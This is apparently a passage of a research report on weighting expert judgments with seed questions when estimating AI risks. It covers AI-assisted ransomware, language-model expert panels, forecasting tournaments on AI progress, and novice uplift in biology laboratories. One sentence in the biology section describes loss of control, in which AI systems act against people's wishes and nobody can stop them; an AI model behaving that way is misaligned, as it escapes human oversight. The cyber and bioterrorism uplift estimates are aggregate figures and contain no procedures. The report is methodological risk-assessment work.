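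The analysts fitted a distribution to each answer and ran the simulation with one expert's inputs at a time, choosing the experts with equal probability. The result is an equal-weighted average of the experts' distributions for the yearly loss. Murray and colleagues gave the experts simple calibration exercises as preparation, but performance on questions with known answers did not affect the weights.

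Instead of using seed questions, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. This check is a poor substitute for seed questions because it rewards agreement, and a whole group can be wrong, as the equal-weighted medians for dry deposition showed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

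The difficulty with seed questions is finding suitable ones. Adding 15 questions to the 100 estimates would increase the experts' workload only a little. The answer format would not be a problem, because the analysts could read 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles off the distributions they already fit.

### A possible seed for each input

The table lists a suggested seed question for each type of input. It also shows how close each question is to the input's value without AI and whether the answer exists yet.

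| Input | Possible seed question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | How many ransomware groups will name a new victim on their websites next month? | Same subject, prediction |
| Attempts per attacker | How many attacks per 1,000 customers did a large email provider block last quarter? | Adjacent subject, retrodiction |
| Success at each step | In what share of last year's practice attacks on a replica network did the testers gain administrator rights? | Adjacent subject, retrodiction |
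| Loss per attack | What median ransom did an insurer's small-business clients pay last quarter? | Same subject, retrodiction |
| Change due to AI | In a trial that has not reported yet, how many more people will complete an attack with AI than without it? | Adjacent subject, prediction |

**Attackers.** Ransomware groups often post victims' names online to pressure them, and security companies track these posts, so an analyst could check the first answer within weeks. But groups split up and change their names, and a victim who pays quickly may never be listed. The analyst would have to choose one company's count in advance and keep that company's staff off the panel.

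A seed question would be especially valuable here, because the experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. For an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks, the nine experts' median answers were 30 attackers and 400 attempts each, which implies six times as many attacks as without AI. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a panel run on the language model GPT-5.1 gave medians of 27 attackers and 310 attempts, or about four times as many attacks as without AI. A panel run on Claude Opus 4.1 gave 175 and 900, or nearly 80 times as many. No plausible error in a step's probability would change the yearly loss as much as the difference between these estimates.

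**Attempts.** Nobody outside a criminal group sees all its failed attempts. Murray and colleagues suggest that companies facing many attacks, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, might notice changes in the number of attempts, so their unpublished records could supply seed questions. The count would depend on how an attempt is defined, since a phishing campaign that sends 5,000 emails could be one attempt or 5,000. A better filter would also raise the number of blocked attacks even if criminals had changed nothing.

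Practice attacks on a replica network, or cyber range, can help test the model's inputs for the steps of an attack because they record failures as well as successes. However, the testers do not risk arrest, and the replica may be better or worse defended than a typical small firm. The results also do not match the model's inputs exactly, because the model uses one probability to cover every time an attacker uses a tactic, while a test may record each use separately.

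Security companies' published statistics are a possible alternative, but they may not be suitable. For example, Murray and colleagues cite an article headlined "44% of ransomware attacks stopped during lateral movement", which means while spreading from one machine to others. Experts may already know this figure. The model also requires a different probability, which is the share of attacks reaching that stage that are stopped there.

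Insurance claims are probably the best source of seed questions about losses, since insurers record them in dollars and experts can reason about them. However, insured firms may pay different ransoms from uninsured ones. The FBI's yearly totals for reported cybercrime losses could provide other seeds if the panel met shortly before publication. Medians make better seeds than averages because one very large payment can greatly change an average.

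Careless wording would also spoil a seed question. The ransomware experts received both the $550,000 average payment and the 30% payment rate, but the question did not make clear whether the average should include victims who paid nothing. The human panel gave the average among those who paid. When Lorenz and Fritz put the question to two panels of language models, four of the five members of each started from $165,000, the average across all victims. Two people could therefore agree about ransomware and still give answers that differ by more than a factor of three. One contributor to the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the modelling project, says that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

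Rare, very large attacks are harder to cover with test questions. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, using historical cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Experts' accuracy on questions drawn from a claims database full of ordinary ransom payments would be weak evidence of how well they can judge the damage from the next such worm.

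**The effect of AI.** Historical records can't supply seed questions about AI systems that don't exist yet. The closest substitute is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before the results of such studies come out, and expect this to be the least noisy check available. However, a study might provide only a few related results, and its volunteers won't be professional criminals. Nobody can run a realistic study of state spies or of an AI system from 2028.

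Experts could also be tested on crime trends. One of the team's models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The team expects the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. But AI ability and crime both keep changing, so it would be hard to tell whether AI had caused a rise in attacks and, if so, which system was responsible. Such a prediction would be more useful for checking the model afterwards than for weighting the experts beforehand.

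Some of these seeds would also be related, because a police operation against one large group could reduce the number of groups, attempts and payments in the same quarter.

The bigger problem is that the seeds work best for the values without AI, where the panel is least needed because the research team set those values itself. The nine experts estimated only what would happen with AI, and for those targets the first four seeds in the table all come from an adjacent subject. An expert who gives good ranges for last quarter's ransoms knows the ransomware business and can judge her own uncertainty. That is useful, but she may still have no idea how many new criminals a much better AI system would attract.

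A reasonable compromise would be to use the seed questions to exclude experts whose ranges are far too narrow and to weight the rest equally. The organisers of the 2018 ice-sheet panel found that the exact weights hardly mattered once they had chosen their eight experts.

### An earlier panel on information security

Analysts have already written seed questions for computer security specialists. One of the panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed in 2008 was on information security, with 13 experts and ten seed questions. Equal weighting had a higher calibration score than performance weighting (0.80 against 0.71), but performance weighting had the higher combined score (1.22 against 0.72).

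The difference in calibration is too small to matter. With ten seeds, moving one true value from one side of a median to the other can change a score from 0.83 to 0.71. Performance weighting had the higher combined score on these seeds, which were also used to set its weights, because it was more precise. Dividing the combined scores by the calibration scores gives information scores of about 1.7 and 0.9. Shrinking every range to about two fifths of its width would produce the same gap.

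The panel is a useful precedent for asking security experts seed questions. It is weak evidence for replacing equal weights in a model of AI-aided attacks, because equal weighting was well calibrated and the panel met long before attackers had language models.

### Language models in place of experts

A human panel can take weeks or months to assess a single scenario. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware panel with GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes for $11. All five panellists were the same language model, prompted to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each gave estimates and reasons, another copy of the model summarised them anonymously, and the panellists then revised their answers.

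Since nobody knows the true values of the risk inputs, Lorenz and Fritz tested the approach on published benchmark results. They hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the hidden score. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands. The panel answered once, without the discussion round. They used Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which has 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

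| Benchmark | Hidden scores | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels used what they knew about the agents to do far better than the simple guess. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions, the correlation between estimates and true scores on Cybench and CyberGym fell from above 0.9 to below zero.

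This task is still easier than estimating cyber risk. A panel that knows one agent scored 60% and another 22.5%, and that the hidden agent's ability lies between theirs, can hardly make a large error. On CyberGym, the largest errors came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. Questions about future AI usually also concern systems that outperform any the panel has seen.

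The ranges were worse than the best guesses, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz call the estimates well calibrated, but they are comparing average predicted scores with average actual scores, not assessing the width of the ranges. They warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

The Classical Model would score the ranges, so these panels would do much worse under it. Suppose an expert intended the ranges as 90% ranges and answered 20 independent seed questions. If the ranges contained 16 of the true values, the calibration score could be as high as 0.62. If they contained only eight, it would be below 0.0001, however close the best guesses were. To apply the method properly, Lorenz and Fritz would have needed to ask for fixed quantiles on the benchmark questions. They asked for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles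 when they repeated the 2018 ice-sheet study, but they pooled those answers with equal weights.

They also compared the language models with human panels. In an earlier study of how AI might help criminals write malware, two groups of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by only 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. For the ice sheets, both language models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median. Neither human panel's estimates had been checked against outcomes, so agreement with them does not show that the models are accurate.

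Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether estimates respond to new evidence. They told GPT-5.1 how far each ice sheet's contribution to sea level had departed from its earlier trend since 2018 (0.2 mm or less). The panel's medians then fell by 11% to 28%, including those for 2300. That seems a large drop for two to five years of nearly unchanged ice loss, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that its size was right.

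Five personas also provide much less independent judgment than five experts. In the first round on ransomware, personas on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the figures were 0.5 and 4.4. Weighting each persona separately by performance would therefore mostly reward luck. Treating each model as one expert would make more sense, though models trained on much of the same text may share mistakes.

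### Answers in the training data

Analysts can stop human experts from looking up the answers to seed questions, but a language model's training data may already include those answers. The model would then give narrow, accurate ranges on the seed questions and receive most of the weight, even though it would have no such advantage on the target questions.

Lorenz and Fritz checked for this in three ways. First, they compared dates. The training data of GPT-5.1 runs to September 2024 and that of Claude Opus 4.1 to January 2025. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared in May and June 2025, so their results should not be in either language model's training data. But an early version of Cybench came out in August 2024, so some of its scores could have been included.

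They therefore asked the models to recall each agent's Cybench score without showing them any other scores. GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4, roughly three to four times as much as in the main test. This rules out simple recitation in the main test, but seeing the other scores might still have helped a model remember the missing one.

The third check is more convincing. On agents whose Cybench results appeared after the training data ended, the error rose only from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.1. Chance could explain these increases, though the check covered just 11 agents for GPT-5.1 and eight for Claude Opus 4.1. Memorised scores probably account for little of the models' accuracy.

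The briefing may instead have leaked some information. Lorenz and Fritz generated the descriptions of the agents automatically, and the one for Claude 4 Opus mentions its higher success rate on Cybench. If the panel saw that description when the agent's score was hidden, it had a hint that an analyst would not give a human expert. Repeating the test without such remarks would show whether they mattered.

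Seeds for language models also become unsuitable over time, because newer models may have seen the answers in training. Two other models in the study, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, were about as accurate as GPT-5.1, but they were released after all three benchmarks, so Lorenz and Fritz do not count their results as free of contamination. The 16 seeds from the 2018 ice-sheet panel would be even less suitable, since scientists have had years to publish the measurements.

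Predictions are safer because no training data can contain next quarter's ransom payments. An analyst could ask human experts and language models for the same predictions on the same day, then score all the answers with the Classical Model once the figures came out.

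## Forecasts of AI progress as seed questions

For several years, forecasters have answered questions about how far AI will have progressed by particular dates, and many of the correct answers are now known. An analyst could reuse some of these questions, or write similar ones, to test experts before asking them about AI risk. Two large collections come from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

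### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some were experts on these risks and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

The follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions (out of 172) that had answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI systems' results in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

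| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts clearly did better, but the Classical Model would give both groups the same calibration score on the first three questions. If the percentages are the chances of a score at least that high, all three results were above each group's median and inside its 90% range. Only the Olympiad result would make the groups' calibration scores differ, because the superforecasters gave it less than a 5% chance.

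Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Individuals did not beat the two simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

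### The expert panel

The institute's second collection is still growing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI company employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Since June 2025, participants have received five or six questions about once a month, with prizes for accuracy.

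For an unknown quantity, the panellists usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles instead of the standard 5%, 50% and 95%. The calibration score still works, with a probability of 25% in each of the four bins, but these quantiles contain less information about how well experts judge extremes. If an expert's ranges are 65% as wide as they should be, an analyst would need about two and a half times as many questions to get evidence of overconfidence as strong as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles would give.

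The published forecasts are mostly panel medians, with respondents weighted to match the people the institute invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, so they get less weight. Cooke and Goossens would call this a census, since the weights depend on how typical respondents are rather than how accurate they are.

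Murphy and colleagues also fit a curve to each person's three quantiles and average the curves. In one question, the panel forecast the share of US work hours in 2030 in which people would use generative AI. The median expert's 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%. The averaged distribution also reflects disagreement between experts, and its quantiles were 7.3% and 34.6%.

Replacing the survey weights with performance weights would turn this average into the Classical Model's pooled distribution. The outer quarters of each distribution would still depend on the fitted curve, the same weakness de Vries and van de Wal found in the 2013 ice-sheet survey.

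Some panel questions could not serve as seed questions. When no public data exist, the institute plans to ask the panel to estimate the true value on the closing date. Scoring experts against that estimate would reward agreement with the panel. Some panellists also work at AI companies and may know unpublished results, though several have declined questions for this reason.

### Forecasts and outcomes

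A third source of known answers is a survey by the AI Digest website, in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but few had more than five years. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* with two forecasts that the institute's panel made for the end of 2026.

| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
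|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 2025 survey | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 2025 survey | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 2025 survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 2025 survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
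| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 2025 survey | 2% | 0.625% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard: difficult programming | Panel's experts | 14% | at least 33% |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Panel's experts | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours |

The median expert's programming forecast seems to have been much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

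But GPT-5.2 got that score on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025, which had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in six. The institute counts the score, so the answer for 2026 can't be lower than 33%, but luck on a short test may explain part of the surprise.

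The last question in the table uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long tasks take human experts and finds the longest ones that an AI system completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year and was close to the superforecasters' 3.5 hours. An analyst using this question as a seed would have to exclude answers given after 8 May, or at least score them separately.

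Which experts get credit can also depend on how a question is worded. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. In the 2025 survey, a question about the risk of AI being used for persuasion had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework during the year.

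### Did accurate forecasters see the risks differently?

In the 2022 tournament, accurate forecasters did not give much higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than everyone else. If they had, performance weights would have moved the panel's answer in that direction. The institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions, with about 42 people in each if all participants were included. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

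The 2025 survey gave a similar result. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The second group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Murphy and colleagues compared forecasts about AI from members of the public with the same people's accuracy in earlier studies. The more accurate forecasters expected slower progress on some questions, such as drug discovery and self-driving taxis, and expected more investment in AI. The correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27.

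These results do not rule out a modest relationship. With 169 people, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck on the short-run questions would also make any real relationship look weaker. If half of the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14.

Luck probably accounts for much of the variation. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulated contests to show that even 100 questions do not reliably identify the best forecasters. Suppose every question has a 50% chance of a yes answer. One forecaster always says 50%, and another says 40% or 60% at random. The second forecaster is worse, but would get the better Brier score in 14% of contests with 100 questions and in 31% of contests with 38.

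Most of the tournament's 38 questions were also about things other than the four AI results in the table. On those four, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, and they had given higher estimates of AI risk. That might be a sign that people who forecast AI more accurately are more concerned about it, but the comparison covers only two groups and four related questions, and the groups differ in many other ways.

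The null result means that giving more weight to accurate forecasters would probably leave the tournament's central risk estimate about where it was. That should somewhat reassure anyone who suspects that the average hides a well-informed minority with very different views. It is also a reason not to use an optimised cut-off, which can give one or two top scorers all the weight. If accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, this amounts to picking one or two risk estimates at random from a panel that disagrees widely.

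The institute's panel may eventually allow a better test. By May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the panel's first and eighth surveys, so researchers can compare their accuracy on a growing set of short-run questions with their long-run forecasts.

### One trend behind many benchmarks

A single breakthrough can raise scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together, so seed questions about benchmarks are likely to be related. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.5, ten seeds are worth at most 4.5 independent ones by the ceiling formula in the section on seed questions. Thirty are worth at most 6.1, a hundred at most 6.9, and no number is worth much more than seven.

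Seven effective seeds can still be enough to identify a badly overconfident expert. An expert whose 90% ranges missed four of seven true values, two on each side, would have a calibration score of about 0.02. But seven seeds are too few to rank 339 experts. Even if all of them gave ranges only 65% as wide as they should be, about 250 would pass a test at the 5% level with ten independent seeds, and more would pass with seven.

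The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. But the ceiling depends on whether the forecasters' surprises are correlated. In 2025 the results were far above the median forecast on Cybench and OSWorld, almost exactly on it for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and below it on SWE-bench Verified. A shared surge would have put all five well above it. The 2022 tournament fits a shared surge better, because AI progress exceeded expectations on all four questions over a longer period.

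An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing questions with different causes. Company revenue, electricity use and public opinion depend partly on AI progress, but also on prices, construction and politics. The analyst can also ask about differences, such as how many points higher the best Cybench score will be than the best OSWorld score. A general surge in AI progress would raise both scores, so its effect on the difference would partly cancel out.

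Wording every question in the same direction makes it easier to see an error that the forecasts share. If progress is faster than an expert expected, test scores fall above the expert's medians but dates fall below them, so the errors can seem to balance. On the four questions from 2022, the expert group's forecasts would have a calibration score of 0.60 if the Olympiad question asked for a date. If that question were reworded so that a higher answer meant faster progress, all four answers would fall in the same bin and the score would be 0.09.

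### When progress changes pace

Someone who forecasts well while AI improves steadily may do badly when progress speeds up or stalls. In the 2022 tournament, people who expected little change scored well, and assuming no change worked about as well as expertise. The same assumption would have failed badly in the 2025 survey. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% when the survey opened to 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and to 40.7% by the end of the year.

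Forecasting skill seems to last in some fields. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. But superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitics, and that record did not prevent them from underestimating AI progress. In 2022 they gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

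It therefore makes sense to treat weights based on AI forecasts as temporary. The Montserrat forecasts lapsed when the volcano's behaviour changed significantly, and an analyst could similarly rescore the experts after a surprising jump in AI ability. Rescoring requires a steady supply of new seed questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, proposes forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away.

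Some questions resolve even sooner. A panel meeting in autumn 2026 could forecast the AI companies' combined revenue at the end of December, the best score on the next quarter's LiveCodeBench problems, and the share of Americans who will name technology as the country's top problem. These are predictions on the same subject as forecasts of AI progress, and Hanea and Nane rank that kind of seed highest. But Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years, and a benchmark question no longer separates experts once scores are near the top.

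New seed questions would show whether experts have kept up with a past change in the pace of AI progress, but not who will anticipate the next one. Experts who expect the pace to change can only allow for it in their ranges, and their calibration scores may suffer for years while progress stays steady. Scoring the same experts before and after a sudden change would show how often the best forecasters stay the best. Until someone does this with AI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues are right to call the use of short-run records for long-run questions an open problem.

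### From capability to harm

Experts who forecast benchmark scores well may not be good at forecasting harm. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted benchmark scores fairly well but got companies' revenue wrong by almost half and public concern by a factor of three. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. However, Epoch AI's comparison uses group medians, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best on benchmarks also did best on the other questions.

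A more direct approach is to use seed questions about harm. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find short-run questions that matter for long-run AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that risk. A question scored highly if its answer was expected to change the estimate a lot, so an event that would change it greatly but had almost no chance of happening scored low.

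Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites (*p* = 0.025). The eight forecasters found questions about concrete harm the most useful, while the experts were more interested in advanced abilities and in whether developers had made AI systems safe. All eight forecasters were fairly sceptical about AI risk, so other people might rate the questions differently.

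These questions are better for updating a risk estimate than for weighting experts. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freeze assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. If that happened, almost everyone would become more worried. If it does not, an expert who gave it a 2% chance and one who gave it 10% will score almost the same, so the result will give little reason to trust one over the other.

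Seed questions about harm work better when they are about quantities that change every year. For example, victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI normally publishes each year's figure the following spring.

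Those forecasts cannot be scored in 2027, because each assumes a pace of progress that nobody will know until 2030. An analyst would need to ask each expert for a single unconditional range. Even then, one year's figure would do little to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate would reach about $27 billion in 2026, between the two forecasts. The total also includes much fraud that has nothing to do with AI.

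A better test would combine several such series, for example insurers' ransomware payments, reported losses from deepfake fraud and the number of serious incidents involving AI agents. It would show which experts can judge how quickly new AI abilities lead to ordinary crime and accidents. The panel's hardest target questions concern harms much less familiar than these. Its median expert gives a 10% chance that, if progress is rapid, AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

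## Biological misuse and loss of control: where known answers run out

A catastrophe on that scale could come from biological misuse, where someone uses AI to help cause an epidemic, or from loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Neither has happened, so seed questions can only cover steps that could lead to one. Researchers have measured several of these steps in biology, but the available measurements for loss of control are much further from the catastrophe.

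### What can be observed in biology

| Quantity | Can an analyst get a true value? |
|---|---|
| AI systems' scores on biology tests | Yes, soon after a release |
| Novices' scores on such tests with AI's help | Yes |
| Share of novices who complete laboratory tasks with AI's help | Yes, from a trial lasting weeks |
| How much AI helps teams of trained biologists design something new | In principle, but trials are much harder to run |
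| How many people would try to cause an epidemic | No |
| How many attempts would succeed, and how many people would die | No |

Even when researchers can measure something, the results do not always agree. The widely used Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI's help scored 28%, and the latest AI models scored 55% to 61% on their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, across several such tests, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. One might expect a similar gain in the laboratory.

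### A trial with forecasts made in advance

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it.

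These percentages would make good seed answers. Until the results came out in February 2026, experts could not look them up and had to estimate them by reasoning. They also cover the same subject as any target question about what novices can do with a later AI system.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts before anyone knew the result. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, contacted the institute in August 2025, the trial's last month. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median forecasts for the share of people who would complete the core tasks.

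| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the internet group may have been wrong by chance. If each person had a 12% chance of finishing, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance cannot explain the error in the forecast for the AI group. If each person had a 27% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280.

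The virologists did worst, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it supports testing experts instead of relying on their credentials.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is a serious weakness in a study of AI's effect, but it matters less for a seed question, which only needs a definite answer. Experts still have to allow for chance in their ranges. The median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 is that 7% of the AI group will succeed. Even an expert certain that each person has a 7% chance should give a 90% range of about 3% to 12% for a group of 77.

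Parry and colleagues scored the forecasters' quantiles on 12 questions with known answers, so they already had most of what the Classical Model needs. The questions probably count as fewer than 12 independent seeds, because many of the answers depend on the same participants and AI models. If every pair had a correlation of at least 0.5, they would count as at most 12 / (1 + 0.271 × 11 × 0.5) = 4.8 independent seeds under Calleo's ceiling formula for related seeds.

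### Errors in opposite directions

Experts had made the opposite mistake about AI's test scores. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters predicted when AI would reach various biological abilities. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also passed a second threshold, for long written answers about biological threats.

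Two answers, one of them uncertain, are too few to set weights, but together with the laboratory trial they show how much the choice of seed questions could matter. Someone who expects AI to be good at everything would do well on the test question and badly on the laboratory question, and a general sceptic would do the reverse. An analyst who used only one kind of question would reward general optimism or scepticism about AI. A mixture would favour experts who can tell when a high test score will translate into practical help, which is closer to the skill a risk estimate needs.

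Experts can also be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose one predicted a low success rate because hands-on skills are hard to learn from text. Growing cells supposedly depends on such skills, yet 55% of the internet group managed it, far more than the trial team had expected. A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, as summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the AI models often gave incorrect advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, better models could remove it, and the expert's correct prediction for 2025 would then be wrong for the next trial.

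Repeating the trial would help with this. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors proposes running such studies about twice a year, with predictions registered beforehand. The first cost $1.9 million, but he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. He also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, since many participants are slow to learn to use it well. This trial covered only novices, so a good record of predicting its results would be weaker evidence that someone can judge the danger from teams of experts.

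### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

A risk estimate has to convert laboratory skill into a chance of disaster. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a simple model. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and made a significant difference in a study of attack planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The expected toll would be about 10,000 deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic.

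Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a much weaker link. They imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So a gain of 20 percentage points slightly more than doubled the risk, while in the terrorism model a gain of 10 points multiplied it by six. Part of the gap arises because the forecasters' figure includes laboratory accidents, which AI-assisted novices would not affect much, and because the trial's tasks are easier than making influenza. But no seed question can show which link is closer to the truth.

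Experts may not even follow their own conditional forecasts. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had matched them by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the median there was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The two panels were different, and some members may have expected better safeguards. Still, an analyst who had used the test result to set the risk at 1.5% would have disagreed with the next panel.

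Knowing who did best on the trial questions would not settle how large the risk is either. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The middle half of those 15 gave answers from 0.01% to 0.725%, so the upper end was more than 70 times the lower.

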